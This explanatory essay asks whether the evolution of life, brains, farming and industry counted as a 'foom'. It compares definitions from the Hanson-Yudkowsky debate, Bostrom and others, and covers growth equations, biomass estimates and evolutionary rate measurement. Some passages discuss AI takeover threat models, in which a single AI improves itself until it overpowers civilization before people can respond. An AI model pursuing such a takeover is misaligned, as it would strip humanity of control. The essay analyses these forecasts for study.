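# Was the Evolution of Life and Brains a "Foom"? Definitions, Time Scales and What They Imply for AI Takeoff

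## What is a foom, and why ask whether evolution was one?

"Foom" is an informal name for a fast, self-amplifying rise in capability. Writers on artificial intelligence mostly use the word for a hypothetical event in which an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, the improved system does even better research, and within a short time its abilities far exceed those of people. Both believers and skeptics have looked for precedents to judge whether this can happen. The candidates are the first self-copying molecules, the first brains, the human species, farming and industry, each of which, on some accounts, changed the pace of everything that followed.

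*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a 2023 LessWrong post by the software engineer snewman, argues that self-improvement in AI may well run into limits. It gives evolution as one example of feedback that did not lead to an explosion. A fitter species grows more numerous, and a larger population has more room for useful mutations. Mutation rates and mate choice, which affect how evolution works, also evolve. Yet snewman saw no "biological singularity". One commenter replied that there had been one, since biology, brains and farming all qualify as fooms and seem unremarkable only because a foom does not feel special from inside. Another saw no foom in biology or brains because the events lie hundreds of millions or billions of years apart.

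The commenters disagreed partly about what "singularity" means, and none of them questioned the dates in the fossil record. In his reply, snewman granted that modern life might well lie beyond a singularity for someone living 20,000 years ago, but he had used the word for something stronger, technology that spirals to effective infinity or at least far beyond the present. The definition matters because people draw conclusions about AI from whether evolution counts as a foom. If it does, fooms are possible, but if four billion years of feedback never produced one, an AI foom would be the first.

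### The debate of 2008

The modern argument goes back to a long series of blog posts that Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky exchanged in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who had earlier been a computer researcher for nine years. Yudkowsky worked on self-improving AI, and on how to give such an AI benign goals, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the book. Both thought that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not arrive within a century. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

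Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. Tool A helps make a better tool B, B helps make a better C, and C helps make a better A. If the cycle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, all the tools can improve quickly. UberTool plans to keep its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually die out, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

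Douglas Engelbart's laboratory was the nearest thing to a real UberTool that Hanson knew of. In the 1960s Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would make his own team better at building computer tools. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and his team had displaced nobody. Hanson attributed this to the thousands of small insights that useful tools need in addition to a few large ones. He argued that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users, and that a single group with a head start cannot supply them alone.

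Yudkowsky replied that a project with UberTool's ambitions would have to be an innovation of the same order as animal brains, human brains, farming and industry. He then objected to that list because farming "sets too low a standard". He also asked Hanson how Engelbart differed from the two earlier successful takeovers of the world, adding that he did not mean farming or industry. He had in mind the origin of life (the subject of his post "The First World Takeover") and the human brain.

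The list was Hanson's own. He saw history as long stretches of steady growth with rare transitions between them, at which a faster growth mode (a period with its own roughly constant doubling time) appeared with little warning. He called these transitions "singularities" and counted perhaps four:

| Transition | Hanson's date |
|---|---|
| Animal brains | about 600 million years ago |
| Humans | about 2 million years ago |
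| Farming | about 10,000 years ago |
| Industry | about 200 years ago |

Hanson inferred from the spacing of these events that another transition was perhaps already due and would be substantially overdue within a century. He expected it to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month. Hanson was the skeptic in the debate because he doubted that one small project would get far ahead of everyone else, but he still expected the world as a whole to speed up enormously. He held the forecast loosely, with a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

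Yudkowsky distrusted the method because, he argued, a trend is only as reliable as the causes that produce it. Moore's law, the steady multiplication of transistors on a chip, came from human engineers who think at human speed, so it is a poor guide to a period in which something else does the engineering. He preferred to reason from the mechanism, even if that gave him only loose conclusions such as "things should speed up here". Both men studied much the same past, Hanson to find growth rates and Yudkowsky to understand what had made them change. Hanson's four transitions leave out the origin of life, which Yudkowsky considered the first great break in history.

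### Rival definitions

The foreword to the debate book defines foom as the ability of generally intelligent AIs to improve their own capabilities very quickly. Yudkowsky's own 2008 statement, which snewman quotes in the original version of his post, is stricter about speed and outcome. He expected a "fast, local increase in capability", where fast meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI would end up far smarter than anything else around and able to deliver, in a short time, technical advances that would take humans decades. His description does not require self-improvement, although self-improvement is central to his explanation of why the increase would happen.

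Hanson later gave the name "local explosion" to the idea he found hard to accept. In a local explosion, one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a single machine that starts out so weak that one person with ordinary tools can usually beat it. Within, say, weeks, the machine can easily take over the world. Hanson objected that the project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, while the rest of the world was trying to do the same thing with vastly more people and money. He argued that feedback does not remove this difficulty if better software helps outsiders write better software nearly as much as it helps the project. He did not object to the idea that smarter machines could raise growth everywhere, even if somewhat unevenly.

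The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wider public, used the term "takeoff" and classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He also defined milestones within a takeoff. At the "human baseline" the system matches one adult with the usual access to information and technology. Past the "crossover" its further improvement comes mainly from its own work. At the "civilization baseline" it equals the present intellectual capability of all humanity. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one and expected a single project to win unless the competitors had joined forces beforehand. He treated these as forecasts about takeoffs, not as part of the definition.

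A more recent definition, from a skeptic, is based on power. A foom has happened if a single AI, or a collective of AIs acting together, quickly becomes much more powerful than the rest of civilization combined, enough to beat everyone else in a conflict without much risk. The definition also requires that humans still be mostly in charge when this happens, a condition specific to AI. "Quickly" means fast enough that the others either do not notice until too late or cannot stop it even if they want to, but the definition sets no specific time.

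*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, by the engineer Jacob Cannell, argues against a scenario in which an AI rises from the capability of one human to that of human civilization in days or hours by recursively improving itself, and then disempowers or destroys humanity. Cannell thinks fast fooms are possible but unlikely. One participant in the discussion of his essay instead endorses a "relatively-slow-foom", in which people and AI systems work together on the first few generations, each of which takes a few months. Some writers have used foom more loosely, for any optimization process that optimizes itself in an open-ended way. Critics of that usage objected that a process can reach great capabilities gradually as well as suddenly.

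These versions use five separate conditions. The first is self-amplification, meaning that the gains feed back into the process that makes them. The second is speed, and the third is the total size of the change. The fourth is locality, meaning that the rise stays within one lineage, group or project, which outgrows all the rest. The fifth, which some versions require, is that outsiders are unable to respond. The table lists what each version states or plainly implies.

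| Version | Self-amplification | Speed | Size of the change | Local | Outsiders cannot respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreword to Hanson and Yudkowsky | yes | "very quickly" | open | open | open |
| Yudkowsky in 2008 | open | weeks or hours | far smarter than anything else | yes | open |
| Hanson's "local explosion" | open | weeks, for example | from below one person to ruling the world | yes | yes |
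| Bostrom's takeoff | yes, past the crossover | any | from one human's level to beyond humanity's | open | open |
| Power over civilization | open | no fixed time | stronger than all others combined | yes | yes |
| *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* | yes | days or hours | from one human to a civilization | yes | yes |
| Open-ended self-optimization | yes | any | open | open | open |

No two rows have the same requirements. The closest two are Hanson's local explosion and the definition by power, which differ on how fast the rise must be. Hanson measures the time in calendar weeks, while under the definition by power a rise could take years and still be fast enough, provided that nobody managed to stop it.

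Growth can also meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a version of foom without self-improvement. He thinks that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm which nobody has yet worked out, and that an AI built on such an algorithm would need very little further work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, to get from unimpressive to superhuman. The leap would come from discovering the algorithm. Byrnes may be wrong about the cortex, but his scenario is coherent, so a sudden and enormous rise need not be self-amplifying. Growth can also be fast and large without being local, as in Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every month.

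The condition about outsiders is the oddest of the five because it depends on who the outsiders are. A government can respond within months to something it has noticed. A species of grazing animal responds to a new predator partly by changing its habits and partly by natural selection over many generations. A rise that takes a hundred thousand years could therefore be too fast for the species it harms, though people who worry about AI would consider it extremely slow. To test a past case against this condition, we have to identify the outsiders and estimate how fast they could change.

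### How a process feeds on itself

Self-amplification is the condition that lends itself best to mathematics. Let x be the quantity that grows, whether it is a population, a stock of knowledge or the quality of a tool, and let its rate of growth depend on how much of it there already is:

dx/dt = k·x^a

Here dx/dt is the amount x gains per unit of time, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and the exponent a sets the strength of the feedback. When a = 0, x gains the same amount every year whatever its size, because x⁰ = 1, and the graph is a straight line. Any a above 0 means self-amplification, since a larger x brings larger gains.

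With a between 0 and 1, the feedback is weak. The yearly gain rises, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With a = 1, growth is exponential. The gain is proportional to x, as with money at a fixed rate of interest, and every doubling takes the same time, ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k. With a above 1, growth is superexponential, and the doubling time shrinks as x rises. For a = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Measured in units of the first doubling time, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so in the formula x doubles infinitely many times and reaches infinity in a finite time.

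Suppose, for example, that four quantities start at 1, grow at first by 0.01 a year (so k = 0.01), and differ only in a.

| Year | a = 0 | a = ½ | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 90 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 99 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100.00 |

The last column has no value in year 100. But in year 50 it is only 2, compared with 1.65 for the exponential, so someone with rough measurements from the first fifty years could easily mistake one for the other. The evidence about ancient life is similarly rough, so an upward-bending curve is not enough to show that growth was superexponential.

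The pace constant k matters just as much to the dispute over evolution. If k is a million times smaller, the values in the table stay the same, but its years become millions of years. A process can therefore amplify itself strongly and still be slow by any human measure for nearly all of its course. Exponential growth can stay slow throughout. At 1% a year, a quantity takes about seventy years to double. The world economy doubles in about fifteen years, and hardly anyone would call an ordinary year of economic growth a foom. Only superexponential growth must eventually become fast on every time scale, and only if nothing interrupts it.

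Something usually keeps a self-improvement loop from exploding. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year on making widgets and invests $5 million in developing a process that is 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. Profit funds research that raises profit, but the effect is far too weak to produce runaway growth. In the comments, snewman gives an AI example, in which a system with an IQ of 180 helps design a successor with 190, which helps design one with 195, and so on. This is literally recursive self-improvement, but each gain is half the size of the one before, so IQ approaches 200 without ever passing it.

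The same threshold appears in a model of AI takeoff by the researcher Tom Davidson, which snewman quotes at length. Davidson defines r as the number of times the quality of AI software doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that the amount of research per year is proportional to the quality of the software. If R is the total research to date, software quality is proportional to R^r, so dR/dt = k·R^r. This is the growth equation again, with r in place of a. The doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. Davidson thought it about 65% likely that r would be above 1 for software. Even then, his best guess was that the acceleration would last only until the software had become a hundred to a thousand times more efficient, because the returns to research would fall along the way.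 Whether growth accelerates and how far it goes before it stops are therefore separate questions.

Every definition in the table allows for an eventual limit. An AI that stopped improving once it was a thousand times as capable as humanity would still meet the definitions of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Cannell. snewman argues that feedback always meets a limit, and supports this by observing that the Earth still exists in its present form. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that evolution was not a foom. Showing that would require evidence that evolution's feedback reached its limit early, or was never strong enough to make the growth accelerate.

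The strictest definitions rule out every past transition, since none in the history of life or society took only weeks. The loosest one includes almost everything, even bacteria in a fresh dish, whose numbers double repeatedly until the food runs out. Between these extremes, the questions worth asking are whether any past transition was self-reinforcing, how much faster it ran than what came before, how far it went, and whether one lineage or group left the others behind. Even the first can't be settled from the equation alone, because it doesn't specify what x stands for. The commenter who counted biology, brains and farming as fooms acknowledged this problem, conceding that none of them has mattered at all when measured by the mass that living things have moved.

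## What should be measured: matter, numbers or design?

The same commenter also judged history by how much things matter, and on that measure the gap between the last few centuries and the eons before them is almost infinite. This is consistent with the concession about mass, because one quantity can stay flat while another rises sharply. But "mattering" has no unit, so nobody can plot it. Hanson and Yudkowsky each needed a more definite measure, and they chose different ones.

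### Counting people and resources

Hanson measured historical growth by "realized capability", by which he meant population and resource use. He stayed largely agnostic about which innovations caused the changes. If farmers live a hundred times as densely as foragers did, capability has risen, whether the cause was better seed, better tools or a better climate. Scholars still dispute the causes of farming and industry, but they can estimate how many people were alive, and Hanson used such estimates to fit a doubling time to each growth mode.

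Hanson defended the choice with the example of a hammer. Its weight and volume determine how hard it is to carry in a tool kit, while its texture and color determine whether it would look good on a wall, so the best description depends on the purpose. To forecast growth, Hanson wanted to use concepts that economists had tested for decades on other growing systems. Yudkowsky answered that the choice of concepts largely determines the conclusion. In his view, grouping brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the single word "singularity" almost completes the argument for treating them alike.

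Yudkowsky also pointed out that a population can shrink when a design improves. He imagined a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy a day and is 20% better at hunting. The new wolves replace the old ones, but the supply of rabbits is no larger and each wolf needs more of them, so the same total catch feeds about 9% fewer wolves. More harmful weapons may also have reduced the human population, although Yudkowsky thought it likelier that they had no effect on it. Similarly, he noted, a machine that cuts costs by 30% may earn its owner very little in an industry that is easy to enter, because competitors buy it too and customers get the benefit.

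### Measuring the search for better designs

Yudkowsky wanted to know how fast a search finds better designs. He thought of natural selection and human intelligence as optimization processes, which search a great many possibilities and hit very small targets among them. Shuffling the parts of a car at random will almost certainly not produce something that can travel. A process that reliably produces cars is therefore powerful, even if it makes only a few.

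His main example was the first replicator. If a pattern picked at random from the universe's tidal pools had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of being a replicator, that chance would rise to 10⁻²⁰ after the replicator had made 10¹⁰ copies of itself. Yudkowsky considered this increase in numbers far less important than the copying errors that came with it. Some of the faulty copies replicated better than the original, so they multiplied and made errors of their own. For the first time, something in the universe was building on its earlier successes, although any mountain on the early Earth probably outweighed all the first replicators together. A star that burned longer or brighter had done nothing to improve the next one.

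He then imagined someone replacing the first few tons of primitive replicators with a few dozen cells from the future, perhaps a single alga and a single bacterium. The mass of life would collapse, but evolution would have jumped ahead by billions of years. Yudkowsky expected the lost mass to return in "a handful of easy doublings". Thirty bacteria, at about a trillionth of a gram each, would actually need about 56 doublings to reach three tonnes, but at one doubling a day that would take less than two months.

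The thought experiment is a good argument against using mass to predict what life is about to do. It is a weaker argument against Hanson's measure, because the advanced cells would soon show up in any count of living things. Yudkowsky accepted that knowledge turns into power "at the tail end of a very long process". On his account, figures for population and resources reflect many improvements in design, but they do so late and sometimes move in the wrong direction.

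For biology, he suggested measuring how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. Biologists can sometimes follow this in living populations, but the fossil record rarely shows it. Hanson had already tried to test the theory another way, by deriving predictions about when growth should have jumped, but found little support for them in fossils or in the history of farming and industry. Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought of deriving such predictions, because too many steps lie between a faster search and anything visible in the record. Hanson answered that he could not see how Yudkowsky could have much confidence in his abstractions if they connected to neither the historical record nor any other data.

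Yudkowsky's defense was that the evidence a theory needs depends on what it is used to predict. A theory must fit the data closely to predict a doubling time, but not to predict that no rabbit fossils will turn up in Precambrian rock, which formed long before there were any mammals. This is reasonable for coarse predictions, but whether a past transition was a foom is partly a question about rates. Nobody has measured the speed of search, so it cannot show whether evolution accelerated. Hanson's growth rates show that growth sped up, but they can't establish on their own that the process amplified itself, with innovations making later ones come faster.

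### Is there a scale of biological progress?

Design might still be measured by ranking organisms by how advanced they are. If later organisms were more advanced, a graph of their advancement over time would show how fast evolution had gone. Biologists before the 1960s widely assumed such progress and placed modern humans at the top. George Williams, an American evolutionary biologist, questioned the usual measures of progress for most of a chapter in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Yudkowsky drew on that critique to explain why he distrusted simple measures of biological capability.

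The most popular measure was the complexity of an animal's body, but an animal can have several bodies during its life, and it is unclear which to measure. A frog's genome has to specify a tadpole as well as an adult, so a frog might rank above a mammal by the amount of development its genome must direct. Williams noted that some life cycles are far more complex than a frog's, and gave the example of the "lowly" liver fluke, a parasitic flatworm. The fluke begins as a larva that swims with tiny hairs and burrows into a snail, where it changes form and produces a second kind of larva by budding. These reproduce asexually and turn into a third kind, with tails, which leave the snail, swim to a blade of grass and become dormant. If a sheep eats the grass, they hatch and grow into adult flukes. The fluke would rank much higher by its whole life cycle than by its adult anatomy, which puts it near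 the bottom.

Competitive success gives no clearer ranking. Williams observed that fishery biologists feared ancient fish such as the bowfin, the garpike and the lamprey because they competed so well with other fish. He also argued that mutation limits how much information selection can maintain in a genome. An apparent upward trend may therefore be some adaptations replacing others as conditions change.

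Later biologists have counted DNA, genes and types of cell. These counts are useful for some comparisons, but they disagree with one another, and none has become an accepted measure of overall progress. An onion cell, for example, has about five times as much DNA as a human cell. Without an accepted measure, neither those who see an enormous acceleration in the quality of life's designs nor those who see only slow, steady improvement can put a number on their claim.

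Yudkowsky also judged the first replicator by its eventual effects. He thought that both he and Hanson suspected life will eventually shape the fate of distant stars that vastly outweigh it. If so, the future of the universe depended on the replicator's few atoms in a way that it did not depend on any other molecules nearby. This gives "mattering" a clearer meaning: an event matters more when more of what happens later depends on it. But measuring that requires a forecast, since the first replicator will have mattered much less if life never leaves the Earth.

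### How much matter have living things moved?

Matter, at least, can be weighed. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the mass of every kingdom of life. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) uses those estimates to compare the mass of living things with that of everything people have built and still use. It puts life at about 1.1 trillion tonnes, not counting water. Plants make up about 90% of this and human bodies about 0.01%.

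In 1900, buildings, roads, machines and other human-made objects weighed 3% as much as living things. Their mass has since doubled about every twenty years, and Elhacham and colleagues estimated that it would overtake living mass in 2020, give or take six years. The date depends on the definitions. Counting the water in living things moves the crossover to about 2037, while counting demolished buildings and other solid waste as human-made mass moves the dry-weight crossover to about 2013. Most of the human-made material is concrete and gravel, so its total mass mainly tracks construction and barely reflects changes in computers or medicine.

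The spread of farming is a fall on a graph of living matter, though it is one of the steepest rises in history on Hanson's graph of population. Elhacham and colleagues report that since farming began, people have roughly halved the mass of the world's plants, from about two teratonnes to one, mainly by clearing and managing forests and by other changes in land use. All the world's crops weigh only about 0.01 teratonnes.

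Human-made mass is the amount that has accumulated, whereas the commenter spoke of mass moved. Hooke (2000), a geologist, estimated that people had moved enough earth in 5,000 years to build a mountain range 4,000 meters high, 40 kilometers wide and 100 kilometers long. He put deliberate earth moving at about 6 tonnes per person a year worldwide and 30 in the United States. Adding erosion from farmland brings his total to about 115 billion tonnes a year, according to a Western Oregon University course exercise based on his graph.

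*Humans are the most significant global geomorphological driving force* (Cooper, Brown and colleagues, 2018) uses mining statistics to estimate that people moved 316 billion tonnes of earth in 2015 through mineral extraction and construction. That is more than 24 times what the world's major rivers carry to the oceans in a year. By the same estimate, people overtook the rivers in the mid-1950s. The comparison somewhat overstates the human lead, because rivers also move sediment that never reaches the sea. In a University of Maine table, meandering rivers shift another 25 to 40 billion tonnes a year from one bank to the other. The table also gives a much lower human total of 30 to 35 billion tonnes, which is no more than rivers move. Whether people move more earth than rivers therefore depends on which estimate is right and on what counts as moving.

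Researchers can also measure how much living things move. In *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025) multiplied each species' total mass by the distance it actively travels in a year, including travel by car, train and plane for humans. According to Nature Asia, the human total was more than 40 times that of wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods (a group that includes insects and spiders) combined.

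The commenter's concession is therefore probably false at the Earth's surface, and became false only recently, but it easily holds for the planet as a whole. The Earth weighs about six billion teratonnes, so everything people have built amounts to roughly one part in five billion. The 150 cubic kilometers of earth in Cooper and colleagues' annual estimate would form a layer about 0.3 millimeters thick if spread evenly over the globe. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* says that the Earth still exists in its current form, which is also true on this scale, but it would remain true even if a process transformed everything that lives on the surface.

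### What each measure can detect

A verdict on a past foom should name its measure, because each one is blind to some of the changes in dispute.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Matter built or moved | Industrial construction and large changes in vegetation | The first replicators, or a better design that weighs no more than the old one |
| Population and resource use | The growth of a species or an economy, whatever caused it | Gains that competition cancels, as with the wolves, and the reason growth sped up |
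| Complexity of organisms | Change in one stated feature, such as the number of cell types | Progress overall |
| Speed of search | In principle, whether improvements themselves came faster | In practice, most of the deep past, for which nobody has readings |

A worldwide total of any of the four cannot show whether a rise was local, because that depends on how one group fared against the rest. Human bodies are a negligible part of all living matter, but Our World in Data puts them at more than a third of the mass of all mammals, with livestock and pets at 59% and wild mammals at 5%. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), the mass of livestock has risen by 400% over the past two centuries, while that of wild mammals has fallen by 70%. A graph of total mammal mass would not show that humans and their animals had displaced nearly all other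 mammals.

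## How short must a transition be to count as fast?

Two people who agree on what to measure can still disagree about whether it rose quickly. In the comments on *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a skeptic put the Earth at 4.5 billion years old, single-celled life at 3.5 billion, multicellular life at 1.5 billion and animals with brains at half a billion, and saw no foom in that timeline. Someone who did see a foom replied with later dates that don't conflict with the skeptic's. In that timeline, animals with the relevant kind of brain are less than 10 million years old, their population has noticeably exceeded that of their competitors for less than 100,000 years, and they landed on the Moon less than 100 years ago.

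The skeptic's list has gaps of one billion, two billion and one billion years, then half a billion to the present, so it shows no steady acceleration. In the reply's list, each date is a hundredth or a thousandth of the one before. Together, the lists form a single history with a very long slow part and a very short fast one. The skeptic started with the planet because the question was about life and brains in general, while the reply started with the one lineage that eventually built rockets. The reply also moved from brains to population to engineering, so its acceleration spans three different quantities.

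### Four clocks

Part of the disagreement comes from timing the same events in different ways. There are at least four clocks that someone might use.

The calendar clock counts years. The skeptic used it, and so did Bostrom when he sorted takeoffs by whether they last minutes, months or decades. The growth clock measures a transition against the pace of growth before it, so a change that takes 2,000 years is abrupt if the population used to take 200,000 years to double. The step clock counts the process's own steps, such as generations for natural selection or thoughts and experiments for a human inventor. The response clock measures the length of the transition against the time outsiders need to respond.

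Farming gives a different result on each. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, dates the beginning of agriculture to around 9000 BC in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson estimated that farming became the larger part of the world economy around 4700 BC, after farming populations had been growing for several millennia. The transition therefore took about 4,300 years. Hanson also estimated that the economy doubled every 230,000 years under foraging and every 860 years under farming.

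| Clock | Unit | Length of the transition to farming |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | years | about 4,300 |
| Growth | one doubling of the foraging economy | about 2% of a doubling |
| Steps | human generations of 25 years, or yearly harvests | about 170 generations, or 4,300 harvests |
| Response | the time outsiders need to adapt | depends on how they adapt |

The step clock depends heavily on what counts as a step. A human generation takes about 25 years, but wheat produces a new generation every year, and a farmer can choose which seeds to keep after each harvest. If each of those 4,300 steps took a second, the whole transition would take 72 minutes. Yudkowsky had this clock in mind when he refused to extrapolate Moore's law to a period when something faster than a human does the engineering.

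On the response clock, the most obvious outsiders are the remaining foragers. In 4,300 years, an economy that doubles every 860 years grows 32-fold, while one that doubles every 230,000 years grows by 1.3%, so foragers who multiplied at their old rate could not keep up. But the transition was slow enough for foragers to copy their neighbors, since they had many generations in which to do it. If the farming economy grew at the average rate, a forager who lived to sixty would have seen it grow by only about 5%.

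### Two tests that use the growth clock

In *The Growth Groove Game*, a blog post about the causes of long-run growth, Hanson calls the past transitions quick because each took much less than one of the old doubling times, though more than one of the new. The transition to farming easily meets this relative test. It took 4,300 years, which is a fiftieth of a foraging doubling time and five farming doubling times. The transition to industry meets the test by a smaller margin. The 1998 paper has an intermediate stage of growth that became dominant in 1730 and gave way to the modern rate in 1903. Those 173 years are a fifth of a farming doubling time and about eleven and a half modern doubling times.

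The test is easier to pass than it looks, because any new mode that grows hundreds of times faster than the old one will pass. Hanson suggested thinking of an economy in transition as an old sector and a new one growing side by side. Suppose the old sector barely grows and the new one doubles every D years. To go from 10% of the total to 90%, the new sector must grow from one ninth of the old one's size to nine times its size, a factor of 81, which takes log₂ 81 ≈ 6.3 doublings. With D = 860 years, the transition lasts about 5,500 years, which is well above 860 and far below 230,000. Passing the test therefore mostly shows how much faster the new growth is, and gives little independent evidence that it started suddenly.

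Hanson's dates also seem to get closer together as they approach the present. *The Growth Groove Game* dates animals to about half a billion years ago, humans to 2 million, farming to 10,000 and industry to 200. Animals are therefore about 250 times as old as humans, humans 200 times as old as farming, and farming 50 times as old as industry. But the last ratio depends on when it is calculated. If farming began in 8000 BC and industry in 1800, farming was about 200 times as old as industry in 1850 and will be about 25 times as old in 2200. The reply's timeline has the same weakness, since the Moon landing will be more than 100 years old after 2069.

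Counting doublings avoids this problem for modes that have already ended. The figures below come from Hanson's 1998 paper, with 1730 as the end of the farming mode.

| Growth mode | Length | Doubling time | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size in animals | about 550 million years | 34 million years | 16 |
| Foraging | about 2 million years | 230,000 years | 8.7 |
| Farming | about 6,400 years | 860 years | 7.5 |

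Foraging lasted about 300 times as many years as farming, but nearly the same number of doublings. Measured in doublings, then, transitions have hardly been coming faster. Hanson's forecast of another transition relies on this rough regularity, which is based on only two or three cases. He also cautioned that brain size isn't directly comparable with economic output, so the first row is only a rough guide.

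Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different test in 2018. He called an AI takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one, and so on. The one-year version combines two clocks, because it fixes the scale in calendar years but tests whether growth passed through an intermediate pace on its way up, which is a relative measure. The general version keeps only the growth clock, because it tests only whether a doubling in 4n years came before a doubling in n years. The test is also relevant to the response clock, since an earlier four-year doubling would give people some warning.

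AI Impacts applied the general version to estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, and found two apparent exceptions in history. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years. Records for that period are sparse, but at the pace just before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. In a third case, which came close to being an exception, output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years up to 1200. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was probably recovery.

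By this test, farming was a fast takeoff and industry a slow one. Industrial growth was far quicker in years, but it counts as slow because the economy went through intermediate growth rates before reaching it. The result is provisional because AI Impacts marked the spreadsheet behind the check as temporarily wrong in May 2020, though the conclusion was still on the page after its last update that September.

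Christiano's test also measures output, not capability. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually for years while it drives only a small part of the economy. World output would hardly change until that part was about to overtake the rest, and would then jump. The same two-sector arithmetic applies here, with AI in place of farming. A takeoff that seems slow to the engineers building the systems could therefore seem fast to anyone who watches only economic statistics.

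### Why short intervals look fast

Saying that recent change is faster than ancient change requires comparing a rate over a short interval with a rate over a long one. Biologists have known for decades that such comparisons mislead. In 1983 the paleontologist Philip Gingerich collected rates of change in the size and shape of animals, from laboratory experiments to the fossil record. His intervals spanned seven orders of magnitude, and the shortest gave the highest rates, according to *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* (Harmon, Pennell and colleagues, 2021). Later studies found the same pattern in DNA and in the formation of new species.

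A common unit for such rates is the darwin, defined as

rate = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt

where x₁ and x₂ are the sizes of some feature at the beginning and end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. Suppose that a ten-centimeter lizard becomes 1% longer in ten years. Its rate is almost 1,000 darwins. At that rate its descendants would be about two kilometers long after 10,000 years.

Real lizards stay small because size goes up in some decades and down in others. A rate measured over a long interval averages in these reversals, which a short interval can miss if it falls within a burst of growth. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* gives this averaging as one of two main explanations for the pattern, in culture as well as biology. The other is that a rate has time in its denominator, so a plot of rate against time partly plots time against itself. Hunt (2007), in *Rates of Phenotypic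 Evolution*, lists both among the proposed causes.

The size of the effect depends on how change accumulates. If net change over an interval of length t is proportional to t^b, the rate, which is change divided by time, is proportional to t^(b−1). A steady trend has b = 1, and its rate is the same over any interval. A random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go up or down, has b = ½. Over an interval a hundred times as long, its net change is only ten times as large, so its rate seems to be a tenth as high. If a feature varies within fixed bounds, b is close to 0 over long periods, and the rate over an interval a hundred times as long falls to about a hundredth.

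*Three modes of evolution?* (2024) finds b close to 0 in fossil series, where changes over a hundred years are as large as changes over a hundred thousand, and a shift to b = ½ over still longer periods. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, tested the division into distinct modes on thousands of records of vertebrate body size and found no strong support for it. They did confirm that the amount of change in body size is only weakly related to the time available, except over the longest periods.

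The same pattern appears within the fossil record alone, where a short interval tens of millions of years ago also tends to look fast. Harmon and colleagues therefore reject the seemingly simpler explanation that evolution is speeding up and the short intervals are mostly recent. They warn that biologists are liable to "confuse the young with the fast" when they compare intervals of different lengths.

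Measurement error can make evolution look faster over shorter intervals even where nothing evolved. If the lizard's extra 1% came from misreading the ruler, the error would produce a rate of almost 1,000 darwins over ten years, but only 0.01 over a million years. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, argue that such error accounts for nearly all of the pattern. In five datasets covering DNA, body size and the birth and extinction of species, they randomly shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals. This erased any real link between change and time, yet rates still fell with longer intervals much as before. In the largest dataset (5,886 observations), a curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in rates, while curves fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6% on average. Simulated family trees, which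 contained no measurement error, showed the pattern only after they too were shuffled.

The experiment shows that in most of these data, the amount of change is nearly unrelated to the length of time. It is weaker evidence that error is the reason. Real change within fixed bounds would produce the same pattern, and Harmon and colleagues had already pointed out that the lack of a relationship can't show which explanation is right. The DNA data also contained some real signal, since the shuffled curves did substantially worse than the real one.

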